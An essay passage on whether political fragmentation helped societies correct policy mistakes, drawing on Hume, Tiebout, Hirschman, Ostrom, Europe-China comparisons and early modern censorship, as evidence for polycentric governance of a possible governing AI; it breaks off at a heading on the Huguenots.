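# Political fragmentation and error correction in history as evidence for polycentric AI governance

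## The argument from history and how to test it

Polycentric governance is rule by many centres of decision that act with some independence under some shared rules. Under unified rule, one authority's decisions bind the whole region. Writers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about which recovers better from mistakes, and artificial intelligence has revived the question. A governing AI (an AI system that makes or enforces the rules people live under) might have slightly wrong values. For example, it might give too little weight to privacy or to people whose interests its designers forgot. An official with the same flaw affects one office, but a single AI system that governed everywhere would apply the flaw everywhere, and nobody would live under different rules that could make it visible.

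Some writers on AI propose keeping many jurisdictions (territories or communities with authority to make and enforce their own rules) as one safeguard. Their evidence is largely historical. They point to Europe's competing states, which the economic historian Joel Mokyr largely credits for the continent's intellectual growth, and to the American states, which the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis likened to laboratories.

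### The four steps and where they come from

The argument has four steps. Jurisdictions that decide separately choose different policies, so some avoid a mistake that others make. The damage stays within the jurisdictions that made the mistake. Because other jurisdictions have different policies, people can compare results. Based on this comparison, people leave the places that do badly, or governments copy the places that do well.

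If polities make different choices and the damage from each choice is contained, they will not all suffer from the same mistake. Ending a mistake within one polity also requires someone to notice that results differ elsewhere and be able to act on it. Much of the historical dispute is about whether anyone could do this.

David Hume gave an early version of the argument in his 1742 essay *The Rise of Arts and Sciences*. He thought nothing favours learning more than a group of neighbouring independent states that trade with each other. Rivalry, he argued, makes each nation slow to adopt another's opinions, and a fashionable idea "receives a check in some state or other". The French had embraced the philosophy of Descartes, but other nations soon found its weaknesses. Newton's theory met its severest scrutiny outside England. Hume contrasted this with China, one empire with one language and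 one law, where the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread throughout the empire and nobody had the courage to dispute it.

Hume's essay is less one-sided than this summary suggests. He described the Catholic Church before the Reformation as "really one large state within itself", and under it the schools of a politically divided Europe all taught the philosophy of Aristotle. Political division did little to produce variety while a single authority governed learning across borders. In a footnote, Hume also allowed that China's emperor was not absolute in practice, because the empire had no serious foreign rivals. It therefore neglected its army, he argued, and since a weak army could not put down a general rising, the emperor had to hold his governors to general laws.

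Montesquieu drew the political half of the contrast in the same decade. He argued that geography had divided Europe into nations of moderate size, and that a nation of that size would decay and fall prey to its neighbours if it abandoned the rule of law. Asia's wide plains, in his view, produced great empires that only despotism could hold together. The Dictionnaire Montesquieu, a scholarly reference work, says that he reduced an extreme diversity of Asian societies to rigid schemas. His picture of Asia is therefore poor evidence for his idea that rivals punish bad government, though the idea is worth testing.

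Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, put more emphasis on correcting mistakes than on choosing well. He favoured limited reforms, which he called piecemeal social engineering, over remaking a whole society from a blueprint. Gedutis (2003), in *Science and the Idea of Social Engineering (I)*, summarises the parallel Popper drew between science and the open society, which is that both depend on critical thinking and a readiness to admit mistakes. This does not require more than one jurisdiction, since a single government can do much of what Popper wanted by trying a reform in one province, letting people criticise the result and dropping what fails. A historical comparison of many states with one therefore also has to consider how much criticism and experiment the single state allowed.

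The idea that people can judge a government by moving comes from the economist Charles Tiebout. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) addresses the fairly narrow problem of how a government can learn which public services people value. It cannot just ask them, because each person gains by understating how much they want a service and letting others pay for it. Tiebout's solution was that towns offer different bundles of services and taxes, and families reveal their preferences by moving to, or staying in, the town whose bundle suits them best.

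The model makes the strong assumptions that people move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that everyone lives on dividends, so no job ties them to a place, and that there are no spillovers, meaning harms or benefits that one jurisdiction's policy causes in another. Tiebout knew that real towns do have spillovers. For example, a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and loses when its neighbour enforces the law badly. The assumption about knowledge has also caused problems. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes two findings that seem to conflict, that areas with many local governments supply public goods more efficiently than consolidated ones, and that ignorance among citizens is widespread. Both could be true if a few well-informed movers are enough to keep governments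 efficient.

Tiebout's model has a more basic limit as an account of error correction. In its strict form, nobody is mistaken and the towns' policies never change, so no government learns anything. Tiebout explained how variety can satisfy people who want different things, such as a beach or good schools. His model does not cover governments that mistreat people who cannot leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Albert Hirschman (1978), also an economist, examined how people's departure affects the place they leave. He distinguished exit, which here means moving to another jurisdiction, from voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improvement. Exit can discipline a ruler. Hirschman cited Montesquieu's observation that once merchants could send their wealth abroad untraceably as bills of exchange, princes had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. But exit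 can also protect a bad policy by removing the people who would have complained. In Italy before the First World War, emigration and the socialist vote moved in opposite directions. Hirschman thought this effect also had some benefit. Many of the countries people were leaving extended the right to vote in the same period, and he suspected that the departure of the discontented had made this feel safe.

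Governments also react to exit in different ways. In the 1950s, Ireland and East Germany were losing people fast enough to frighten their leaders. Ireland adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to give people a reason to stay. Emigration fell in the following decade, although Hirschman left open whether the plan or a weaker British economy was responsible. East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Hirschman added that the power to leave depends on wealth and, in the United States, on race. He also wrote that owners of capital use this power against reform as well as abuse, moving their money out when a government proposes to tax their privileges.

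The word "polycentric" entered this debate through Vincent and Elinor Ostrom and their colleagues. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) challenged the view that an American metropolis with dozens of overlapping governments was chaotic and needed a single dominant centre, which they called "Gargantua". Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Her *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* treats every change of rules as an experiment with a real chance of failure, because there are far too many possible combinations of rules for anyone to work out the best one beforehand. A single authority over a coast has to run each experiment on the whole coast at once.

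Ostrom wanted larger governments to deal with the failures of fully decentralised systems. These failures include local tyrannies, which are worst where leaving is hard, communities that exclude people on bad grounds, and communities that keep a tolerable rule and stop looking for a better one. In the Maine lobster fishery, groups of fishermen who work from a single harbour, known as "harbor gangs", control who may set traps in their waters, while the state bans taking egg-bearing lobsters and lobsters outside certain sizes. In the late 1920s stocks were very low and many places were failing to enforce the rules. The state intervened, partly by threatening to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s compliance had largely returned and the stocks had rebounded. This is a mild instance of outside correction, in which a higher authority or another power ends a local mistake.

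The Maine case also differs from political fragmentation, which is the division of a region among several jurisdictions, none of which rules the others. Early modern Europe was fragmented in this sense, but the lobster harbours had a state above them, and the American states have a federal government and a constitution. Enthusiasts for history tend to blur this difference, but evidence from one arrangement does not automatically apply to the other.

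### An example with ten jurisdictions

Ostrom illustrated the benefit of dividing authority with a coast where each policy change has a one in ten chance of failing. With one agency, a change fails along the whole coast one time in ten. With three independent authorities, that happens only one time in a thousand. (The figure printed in Ostrom's text is one in a hundred, which is correct for two authorities.)

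Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and whoever decides it has a 20 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. Under one ruler, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone lives under the error and an 80 per cent chance that no one does. If we split the same population equally among ten jurisdictions that decide independently, each with the same chance of error, the expected share of people living under the error is still 20 per cent.

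Division changes the spread of outcomes. The probability that all ten jurisdictions err together is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million, and the probability that more than half err is about 0.6 per cent. But all ten get the answer right with a probability of about 11 per cent, against 80 per cent for the single ruler, so the divided world usually contains at least one mistake.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harm grows with the share of the world an error covers. If an error that covers the whole world is exactly ten times as bad as one that covers a tenth of it, a united world and a divided one suffer equal harm on average. Division is better at this stage only if the worldwide error is more than ten times as bad, for instance because it leaves nobody outside to notice it or take in refugees, or because it may never end.

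The average improves only if jurisdictions learn. If, in each period, half of those in error see that others are doing better and switch, the expected share under the error falls from 20 per cent to 10 and then to 5. The single ruler has no neighbour to learn from and has to discover the mistake from evidence at home.

Policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one jurisdiction to others, happens whether or not the policy works, so copying is not necessarily learning. Suppose that in each period one jurisdiction, chosen at random, adopts the policy of another, also chosen at random. If two of the ten have the wrong policy and eight have the right one, the chance that a jurisdiction with the right policy copies one with the wrong policy is 8/10 × 2/9, the same as the chance of the reverse (2/10 × 8/9). The two chances are equal for any other split too, so the expected share with the wrong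 policy stays at 20 per cent however long the copying goes on. Eventually all ten agree, and because the expected share is still 20 per cent, the chance that all ten are wrong must be 20 per cent. Random copying has raised the risk of universal error from one in ten million back to one in five, the same as under one ruler.

A modest bias in copying makes a large difference. If a switch from wrong to right is one and a half times as likely as the reverse, the chance that all ten end up wrong falls to about 3 per cent. If the bias favours the wrong policy instead, perhaps because it brings governments more revenue or larger armies, the chance is about 51 per cent, and the divided world does much worse than the single ruler.

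The figure of one in ten million assumes that the ten jurisdictions make their mistakes independently, which may not hold even before copying starts. Jurisdictions that share a religion or a financial system are prone to correlated errors, meaning mistakes with a common cause, and their separate probabilities of error then can't simply be multiplied.

### Factual errors, value errors and hindsight

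The example treats all errors alike, but historical errors include two kinds that must be distinguished. A factual error is a policy that fails to achieve the ruler's own goals because it rests on a false belief about the world. For example, a king orders farmers to sow a new seed, expecting more grain, and the harvest shrinks. A value error is a policy that achieves the ruler's goals when the goals themselves are wrong, as when a king wants a country of one faith and achieves this by expelling everyone of another.

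Comparison works differently in the two cases. The king with the bad seed and his neighbour both want grain, so the king has reason to accept the neighbour's fuller barns as evidence. A king who has expelled a minority may look at a tolerant neighbour and see only a failure to do the same. The neighbour's example gives him a reason to change if intolerance loses him something he cares about, such as taxes or soldiers, or if his own subjects can force a change. Otherwise the victims learn from the comparison, but the policy stays the same. Many policies mix the two kinds of error. A court that burns witches, for example, acts on a false belief about what causes hailstorms and also on a view of what it may do to a suspect.

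The distinction matters for AI because the worry is that a governing AI might have slightly wrong values. A case where governments dropped a failed economic theory is weaker evidence that value errors get corrected than a case where they stopped persecuting people.

It is hard to establish that a past policy was an error. Factual errors can at least be judged by the ruler's own standard, but the verdict still depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a sensible gamble can turn out badly. Value errors are judged by the standards of later observers, who inherited their values from the winners of the contests being studied. If competition between states had favoured crueller values, people today might well count their spread as progress. This circularity cannot be fully avoided, but it is less serious where people at the time objected, especially those who suffered, because their objections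 do not depend on who won later. The historical list also leaves out errors that nobody has yet recognised, which makes the past look better at correction than it was.

### Four questions for every case

Error correction means ending or reversing a mistaken policy. Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a currency regime and a witch hunt.

A description of the mistake has to include the policy, the standard it failed to meet, and whether the fault lay in a belief or a goal.

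The argument can be tested by checking which jurisdictions avoided a given mistake. If none did, having many of them made no difference. If some did, the reason matters, because a government that lacked the means to make a mistake has not shown better judgement than one that made it.

A test of the argument has to measure both how long a bad policy lasted and how many people it harmed. Three years of a bad policy in a country of several hundred million people can do more damage than a century of it in a small principality.

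What ended the error is the hardest question to answer and the one that bears most directly on the argument. A government may have changed course because it copied a neighbour or because too many of its people left. It may also have done so because of protest at home, a ruler's death, an invasion or an order from a higher authority. Copying and exit are evidence for having many jurisdictions, while an order from above is evidence for having an authority over them. Protest at home could have happened under either arrangement.

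The seven historical cases below range from Europe's rival states and unified China to segregation in the American South. They include some of the best evidence on each side. The countries that left the gold standard in the 1930s suggest that governments learn from one another, while Southern slavery and segregation show that a local wrong can persist despite better examples elsewhere. The cases are not a random sample of past policies, so counting successes and failures would not show how often fragmentation corrects mistakes. They are better suited to finding the conditions under which correction worked.

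## Europe's competing states and unified China

Around 1400, one government ruled China, while Europe had dozens of independent states. China was ahead of Europe in many technologies. Four centuries later, Britain was industrialising and its neighbours were starting to, but China was not. Many economic historians think Europe's division was part of the reason, because no single ruler's mistake could hold back the whole continent. They often illustrate this with two stories about ships.

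### Columbus and Zheng He

Christopher Columbus wanted a ruler to pay for a voyage west to Asia. The king of Portugal turned him down in the 1480s. Isabella of Castile and her husband Ferdinand agreed to back him in 1492, although a committee of experts had advised them against the plan. By then, China's Ming dynasty had stopped sending the enormous fleets that the admiral Zheng He had led across the Indian Ocean. Jared Diamond, the geographer who made the comparison famous, concluded that an explorer in Europe could always try another court, while in China one decision ended ocean voyages for everyone.

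Columbus's critics were right about the main question, the distance to Asia. He put Japan at less than a quarter of its true distance from the Canary Islands, and his crews would have run out of food long before Asia if an unknown continent had not been in the way. The refusals were therefore not obviously mistakes, and Europe's political division gave the plan more chances of finding a sponsor without correcting them. If each of five courts independently has a one in five chance of backing a proposal, at least one will back it about 67 per cent of the time, whether the proposal is wise or foolish. In this case, the harm to outsiders was immense. Conquest and epidemics killed most of the people of the Americas over the following century or so, and none of them had a say at any European court.

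Zheng He led seven expeditions between 1405 and 1433. A typical fleet had over 300 vessels and 28,000 people, according to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014). Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, traces the end of the voyages to a struggle over money between emperors and their officials. The Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, made officials fund them from the ordinary treasury but put palace eunuchs in charge of the proceeds, so the officials could not spend the income.

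In 1421 lightning burned down the largest hall of the new imperial palace and two others. The emperor feared the fire was a warning from Heaven and invited criticism, and when his officials criticized the voyages he suspended them. He then imprisoned his opponents, restarted the voyages in 1424 and died a few months later. His son cancelled them on taking the throne and died the next year. His grandson revived them in 1430, just after the death of the finance minister, who had opposed them. The officials finally won in 1435, when an eight-year-old became emperor. They disbanded the fleet's troops, broke up or converted the ocean-going ships, and gave the emperor a fixed allowance so he could no longer draw freely on the treasury.

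Policy had changed direction five times in fourteen years, so the voyages ended after a long argument inside one government rather than through a single decision. It is also unclear whether stopping was a mistake. The Yongle emperor had built a new capital, dug a canal and fought the Mongols, and his government printed money until it caused hyperinflation. Siu thinks the voyages made a profit. On this account, officials gave up a profitable venture to regain control over imperial spending, which may have been reasonable.

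Chinese merchants also kept sailing. Smuggling increased sharply in the late 1430s, with coastal officials tolerating it or joining in, and in 1567 the court legalised private overseas trade. Diamond's point holds only for the state fleet, which nobody else in China could take over once the court had given it up. A captain whom the court would not employ could turn to smuggling, but there was no other emperor he could serve. Some later emperors wanted to send out fleets again, but their officials stopped them.

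### How division might have helped

The economic historian Eric Jones revived the argument of Hume and Montesquieu in the 1980s. He argued that Europe's rulers competed for skilled people and taxpayers, who might move to a neighbouring state, and that this competition discouraged the rulers' worst abuses. Like Diamond, the historian Walter Scheidel stresses that no authority could stop an innovation across the whole continent. A king could ban a book only in his own kingdom, for example. Scheidel also thinks that war pushed states to improve their institutions.

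Joel Mokyr puts more emphasis than the others on a further condition, the Republic of Letters. Scholars in this network exchanged letters and books across European borders and judged each other's work. Mokyr describes it as a market for ideas, in which thinkers competed for a reputation that could win them a post at a court or university. Political division meant that people with unwelcome ideas could escape persecution by crossing a border, and the network gave them a far larger audience than any one state could. Mokyr's Europe was therefore polycentric as well as fragmented, because its many centres shared rules of argument. The usual contrast is with China's civil service examinations, which rewarded ambitious young men for mastering the Confucian classics and gave them little reason to question the texts.

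Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, but the prize does not settle the argument about fragmentation. The Nobel Prize's public summary, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), credits him with showing that lasting growth needed knowledge of why techniques work as well as how to use them, skilled artisans who could turn designs into products, and a society open to change. It does not list political fragmentation among these requirements. Its example of openness comes from reform within one state, Britain, where interest groups could bargain with each other in Parliament instead of blocking new technology.

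*Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2007), a study of modern countries, places Mokyr at the weak end of the range of views on how much decentralisation helps innovation. Mokyr holds that decentralisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation, and that extreme fragmentation can lead to violence and a complete lack of cooperation.

### Why Europe stayed divided

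The cause of Europe's division matters because it might also have made Europe rich. Diamond attributed the division to "fractured land", arguing that mountains, forests and an indented coastline made Europe hard to conquer. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. Even in China's traditional farming heartland, over 33 per cent of the land lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent in Europe.

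Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs in five-year steps to 1500 CE. In each step a hexagon may enter a border conflict with a neighbour, and this is more likely if its farmland is productive. If the two hexagons belong to different states, the conflict is a war, which state A wins against state B with probability

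A's resources / (A's resources + B's resources) × 1 / (1 + g)

A state's resources are the total productivity of its land, and g measures how much terrain and climate hinder conquest. The winner annexes one hexagon. Border hexagons can also secede, and large states with long frontiers lose more this way.

On flat land with a mild climate, g is zero, and a state with three times its neighbour's resources wins three quarters of their wars. On very rugged land, g is about 2, and the same state wins a quarter of the wars, its neighbour wins a twelfth, and the remaining two thirds end in stalemate.

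The measure of unity is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region's hexagons. It is 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. Over 30 runs, China's average passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and was close to 1 by the end, while Europe's was still about 0.2.

The location of the barriers explains the difference better than their number. Northern China has a large, flat, fertile plain close to the country's other farming centres, and a state that controlled it could overpower the rest. Europe's mountains separate several centres of similar size, and its best land is scattered. In simulations without the obstacles of terrain, climate and sea, China still unified first, but Europe followed a few centuries later. Making all land equally productive while keeping the obstacles barely changed the result. Europe and China unified at a similar pace only with both changes.

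Rome is the obvious exception. Even in simulations that gave Rome a military advantage and made the Mediterranean more fertile, the resulting empires did not regularly reach beyond the Alps. In runs that began with the map of 250 CE, the Roman Empire never re-formed after collapsing, while China reunified after every collapse.

Geography is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that China centralised because it faced a severe threat of invasion from one direction, while Europe faced smaller threats from several. *Why Was Central Europe Characterized by Political Fragmentation?* (Doucette, 2024) points to a political accident. The Holy Roman Empire was about as fragmented as other European states until 1250, when Emperor Frederick II died. His dynasty then fell, and local powers in the Empire gained an autonomy that they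 kept until the modern period.

None of this tests whether division caused growth. The simulation doesn't include invention, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues deliberately left out any effect of fragmentation on the economy. Europe's long coastline may have both kept it divided and made trade cheap, so division and growth could have occurred together without one causing the other.

### Other divided regions, and China's own divisions

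Political division alone was not enough to make a region industrialise first. India had many competing states over the centuries, and Southeast Asia was usually more fragmented than Europe, but neither industrialised first. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe Southeast Asia's states as tiny and fragile, and note that other researchers credit Europe's success to states of medium size. That may be right, but the theory then depends on a particular degree of division, which historians settled on after seeing which region succeeded.

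China was unified for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911. Its divided periods give mixed evidence. During the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), rival courts employed thinkers from competing schools of philosophy, much as Hume would have expected. However, the long division from 220 to 589 CE led to nothing like an industrial revolution. Some of China's most important inventions also came under unified rule. Woodblock printing spread under the Tang dynasty, and movable type, government paper money and new gunpowder weapons appeared under the Northern Song (960–1127). But the Northern Song had powerful rivals on its northern border, so supporters of fragmentation can partly credit competition between states for that period's inventions.

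Modern countries provide a larger sample for a related question, whether countries that divide power internally, between levels or branches of government, innovate more. Taylor measured innovation by patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports, and found that they do not. France, Sweden, Israel and Finland are centralised and innovate at or near the technological frontier, while Australia, Austria and India are decentralised and have not matched the United States or Germany. Taylor suspects that international pressure matters more, which would support an argument about rival states. The finding is mainly evidence against applying the European argument to provinces that share a national government.

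### What cities gained and lost

Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong, who compared Europe and China in a 2011 book, regard political competition in Europe "more as a vice that reduced the possibility of economic growth". It mainly produced war. They argue that war helped European industry, but largely by accident. It drove manufacturers behind city walls, where labour was expensive and capital relatively cheap, which encouraged them to use machines.

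Schönholzer and Weese (2022), in *Creative Destruction in the European State System*, tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of competition between states. They combined maps of every boundary change in Europe between 1000 and 1850 with population estimates for 2,182 cities. Cities that a foreign power took and then lost again show the harm from the upheaval alone, because the same state governed them before and after. Prague, for example, passed from the Habsburgs to Sweden and back within two years in their data. Cities that ended up in a different state also show how much better or worse the new government was.

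On average a city was about 11 per cent smaller in periods when it passed from one state to another, or 16 per cent if the two states were at war. The change of state also brought an immediate gain of about 7 per cent, too little to make up for the upheaval. But the benefits of a better government lasted after the damage had faded. Judged by its effect on city size, the new state was on average about 9 per cent better than the old one. Roughly half of this improvement came from European states getting better in general, and half from better states tending to take cities from worse ones.

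Cities gained less each time they changed states. Those that changed once or twice benefited on balance, but from the third change the harm outweighed the benefits. Southern Europe suffered the most from these upheavals, and its governments did not improve. Schönholzer and Weese speculate that India had too many changes of ruler and China too few.

Ko, Koyama and Sng argue that centralisation gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more vulnerable to occasional population collapses. This is the same trade-off as in the example of the ten jurisdictions.

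Borders also obstructed the movement of talent, on which Jones's and Mokyr's arguments rely. In the working paper *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital*, Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026) used the birthplaces and places of death of notable academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants between 1500 and 1800 to estimate who had moved. When two regions came under the same ruler, migration between them rose by about 90 per cent over the following century, compared with similar pairs that stayed apart. The two groups of pairs had followed the same trend before the change. Places with a 10 per cent larger stock of such people had about 2 per cent more urban growth.

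Comparing places of birth and death misses anyone who worked abroad and came home to die, and the data cover only people famous enough to have left a record. Even so, the result weakens the idea that fragmentation created a free market in talent. Scholars would probably have moved more in a unified Europe, but they would have had nowhere to flee if its ruler turned against them. Mokyr's argument requires borders that scholars can cross and police cannot, and early modern Europe only partly met that condition.

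### Selection for fighting power

States that lose wars lose territory, so competition between states favours whatever helps them win wars. In the simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, victory depends on a state's total resources, not on how well its people live. They give the example of Estonia in 1939, which had a higher income per person than the Soviet Union but could do almost nothing to resist annexation.

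In Europe, military strength and good government overlapped to some extent. Armies needed tax revenue, and prosperous cities could pay more tax. Schönholzer and Weese found that the states under which cities grew fastest tended to have more active parliaments, with weaker evidence that these states had sounder finances. Small, rich states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic survived for centuries among much larger neighbours.

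City growth is a narrow measure of good government, however. A state's cities could grow while it persecuted a minority or traded in slaves. Portugal, the Netherlands, England and France all joined the Atlantic slave trade, and the profits gave each a reason to keep up with the others. On questions of values such as slavery, rivalry could spread an error by making states more likely to copy the wrong policy.

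Competition between states can also end with one state conquering the rest. During the Warring States period, the kingdom of Qin introduced conscription, large irrigation works and land registration, and several of its rivals attempted similar reforms. Qin conquered the last of these rivals in 221 BCE. Its dynasty fell after only 15 years, but the unified empire that people now contrast with competitive Europe was the outcome of competition between states.

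### The four questions

For China, the clearest candidate for a mistake is the ban on private overseas trade, which lasted more than a century after the voyages ended. It was at least partly a factual error, because the court wanted a quiet coast, but local officials would not enforce the ban, which left the trade to smugglers, and pirates flourished alongside them. In 1449 a pirate force began a siege of Guangzhou that lasted for months. For Europe, the mistake is bad city government, inferred from slow growth. This category mixes errors of belief with errors of value.

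Some places in both regions partly avoided the mistake. Fujian legalised coastal shipping after 1452 and Zhejiang after 1472, so even a unified empire had some local variety. Europe had more variety, and some of its states governed their cities much better than others.

China's trade ban lasted about 130 years after the officials broke up the fleet, and nobody has counted the people it impoverished. The European population figures are 50 or 100 years apart, too far to show how long it typically took for a city to get better rule. The population losses from the upheavals are easier to estimate. Schönholzer and Weese's estimates for the 778 cities that changed hands in only one or two periods add up to a loss of about 2.5 million inhabitants between 1100 and 1850. They found little sign that the missing people had moved to nearby cities.

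In China, coastal officials ended the ban by ignoring it and lobbying the court, which is closest to protest at home. In Europe, a badly governed city often got a better government because another state acquired it by conquest, treaty or inheritance. That correction came from outside, from powers that mostly wanted territory. Copying and exit are hard to detect in figures on city size, but the lives of thinkers who fled persecution provide better evidence of exit.

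## Escape from persecution in early modern Europe

In Mokyr's account, thinkers whom one ruler wanted to silence could cross a border and keep working. Escape can rescue the person who leaves and preserve ideas or skills that the persecutor would have destroyed. It can also correct the state they left, if the government stops persecuting because it has lost people or seen them do well abroad. In early modern Europe, there is plenty of evidence of rescue, a fair amount of evidence of preservation, and very little evidence of correction.

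### Banned authors and their books

The French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle (1647–1706) fled his country twice. As a student at a Jesuit college in Toulouse, he converted to Catholicism, then converted back about eighteen months later. French law punished such relapses severely, so he left for Geneva. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle (1647–1706)* describes his return in 1674, in disguise and under a false name. He then taught philosophy at the Protestant academy in Sedan until Louis XIV closed it in 1681. He moved to Rotterdam, where the city set up a school in which he could teach, and soon published a book arguing that a society of atheists could be orderly and moral.

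From Rotterdam, Bayle also wrote against the persecution of Protestants in France. Louis XIV ordered one of these books burned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* (2003) recounts, the French authorities could not reach Bayle, so in 1685 they imprisoned his elder brother Jacob because of the book, and Jacob died in his cell.

Bayle could not return to France, but his writing still reached readers there. In 1684 he founded a journal, *News from the Republic of Letters*, which reviewed new books from across Europe. France banned it the following year, but smugglers brought it in, and according to the Musée protestant's *The Refuge*, people read it even at the royal court. His six-million-word *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, published in 1697, consisted mostly of footnotes, in which he criticised other philosophers and defended religious toleration. Burrows (2023)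 describes a count of the books in 500 private libraries in Paris, based on catalogues from 1750 to 1780. Bayle's *Dictionary* ranked first, together with a poem by Voltaire.

Rotterdam's tolerance had limits. Pierre Jurieu, a theologian who had fled Sedan with Bayle, accused him of atheism, and Bayle lost his professorship in 1693 as a result. But he kept his freedom and used the extra time to write the *Dictionary*.

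The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, describes how smugglers took his banned works out of Italy to Protestant cities, where printers republished his *Dialogue* in Strasbourg in 1635 and published his *Discourses* in Leiden in 1638. Descartes was afraid even in the Dutch Republic, where he held back a finished treatise on physics after hearing of Galileo's sentence. Dutch publishers also took precautions, as when Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on the title page of the *Tractatus* to mislead the censors.

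John Locke left England for the Dutch Republic in 1683, under suspicion because of his links to opponents of Charles II, and wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* there. In November 1688 the Dutch leader William of Orange invaded England with the support of English opponents of James II, Charles's successor. James fled, Locke sailed home in February 1689, and a few months later Parliament allowed most Protestants outside the Church of England to worship publicly. Exiles took part in this correction, but it came largely from outside England and required an army to bring the government down.

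All of these authors except Galileo spent years in the Dutch Republic, and his last book came out there. European History Online's *The Dutch Republic, Centre of the European Book Trade* attributes the trade's success partly to a lack of control, which came from the country's unusual political structure and the absence of a state religion. Immigrants also brought skills, and Bibliopolis' *Foreign trade* lists several Huguenots (French Protestants) among the booksellers and printers who exported books from Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Europe had dozens of states, but banned authors relied heavily on this one, and France came close to conquering it in 1672.

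### What censorship cost Italy

Censorship could suppress existing books, though smugglers could save some of them, and it could also deter authors from writing new ones. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure both losses. They listed scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted their publications in modern library catalogues, and checked which scholars appeared on the Church's Index of forbidden books. The first Roman Index dates from 1559.

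The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications, including later editions, in 1470–1539, but only 27 in 1680–1749. In Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 137 between the same periods. At first, the scholars the Church censored were much more productive than the rest. This gap later narrowed, which is consistent with talented people moving to safer subjects. One of them may have been Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up the subject for church law.

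Italy had other problems, including falling incomes, so Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to separate the causes. In the model, each generation of authors learns from the previous generation's books, and printers choose between conformist books and "revolutionary" ones. Censoring 18 per cent of the revolutionary books reduced the share of authors writing them from 52 to 29 per cent, because every generation had fewer such books to learn from. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher, which means an even larger difference in the publications themselves. About half of the effect came from people switching to safe topics. Falling incomes had only about a quarter of the effect of censorship.

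These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but other work points the same way. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) found that Catholic censorship reduced the printing of forbidden authors and slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

Italy's division into many states throughout this period seems to have protected scholars very little, since Blasutto and de la Croix found that censorship affected all of its regions fairly evenly. The Church could act across the borders of Italian states, much as it had in Hume's description of medieval Europe. It struggled to enforce its bans outside Italy, so borders further north gave scholars more protection.

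*Science under Inquisition* estimates that the Roman Inquisition reduced scientific scholarship in Italy by about 24 per cent. After accounting for migration and the spread of knowledge, it finds that science in the rest of Europe also suffered overall, so the scholars who emigrated did not make up for the damage.

### Did divided regions produce more thinkers?

*Divided into progress!* (Cabello 2026) uses data on cities across Europe from 1100 to 1900. To measure political fragmentation, Cabello drew circles with radii of 100 to 500 kilometres around each city and calculated how concentrated the states inside them were. The resulting fragmentation index is one minus the measure of unity used in the hexagon simulation of Europe and China, so a higher figure means more division.

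Cabello measured a city's creativity by the number of notable intellectuals and artists per inhabitant. Another version of the measure weighted each person by the total length of their Wikipedia pages in all languages. People who moved counted towards more than one city. For 1611, for example, the astronomer Johannes Kepler counted as half a person in Prague and half in Linz.

The study then tested whether fragmentation predicted a city's later creativity, controlling for its existing creativity, population, location and neighboring cities. Fragmentation across the wider region did predict it, but fragmentation close to the city did not. Cities in divided regions also later had more religious diversity and more universities. Their creativity grew faster in times of religious peace and fell less in times of conflict. Cabello attributes the smaller fall to the difficulty of persecuting people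 who can leave. For instance, many of the Jews who left their birthplaces in Italy between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries settled in another Italian state.

Divided regions may have differed from united ones in other ways that helped creativity. Cabello therefore looked for a sudden change in fragmentation whose cause was unrelated to creativity, and found one in the Habsburg family's inheritances. Through marriages and unexpected deaths, Charles V came to rule Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and southern Italy by 1519, an empire nobody had planned. Fragmentation fell sharply in the regions it covered, and their creativity then slowed.

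The Reformation began at almost the same time, which complicates this test. Luther published his Ninety-Five Theses in 1517, and Charles banned Protestantism in the Holy Roman Empire in 1521. Cabello attributes the slowdown to religious conflict. This design can't show whether a larger empire made persecution more effective or the Reformation would have caused a slowdown under any set of rulers.

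Another problem is that when a scholar flees from one city to another, the first city's score falls and the second's rises, so a gap can open between them even though Europe has no more scholars than before. The results are therefore better evidence of where scholars worked than of how many Europe produced.

Rulers could also try to stop their subjects from going abroad. Spanish authorities discovered Protestant groups in Spain in 1557 and 1558. In 1559 they banned Castilians from studying abroad, and in 1568 they extended the ban to Aragon.

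### The Huguenots

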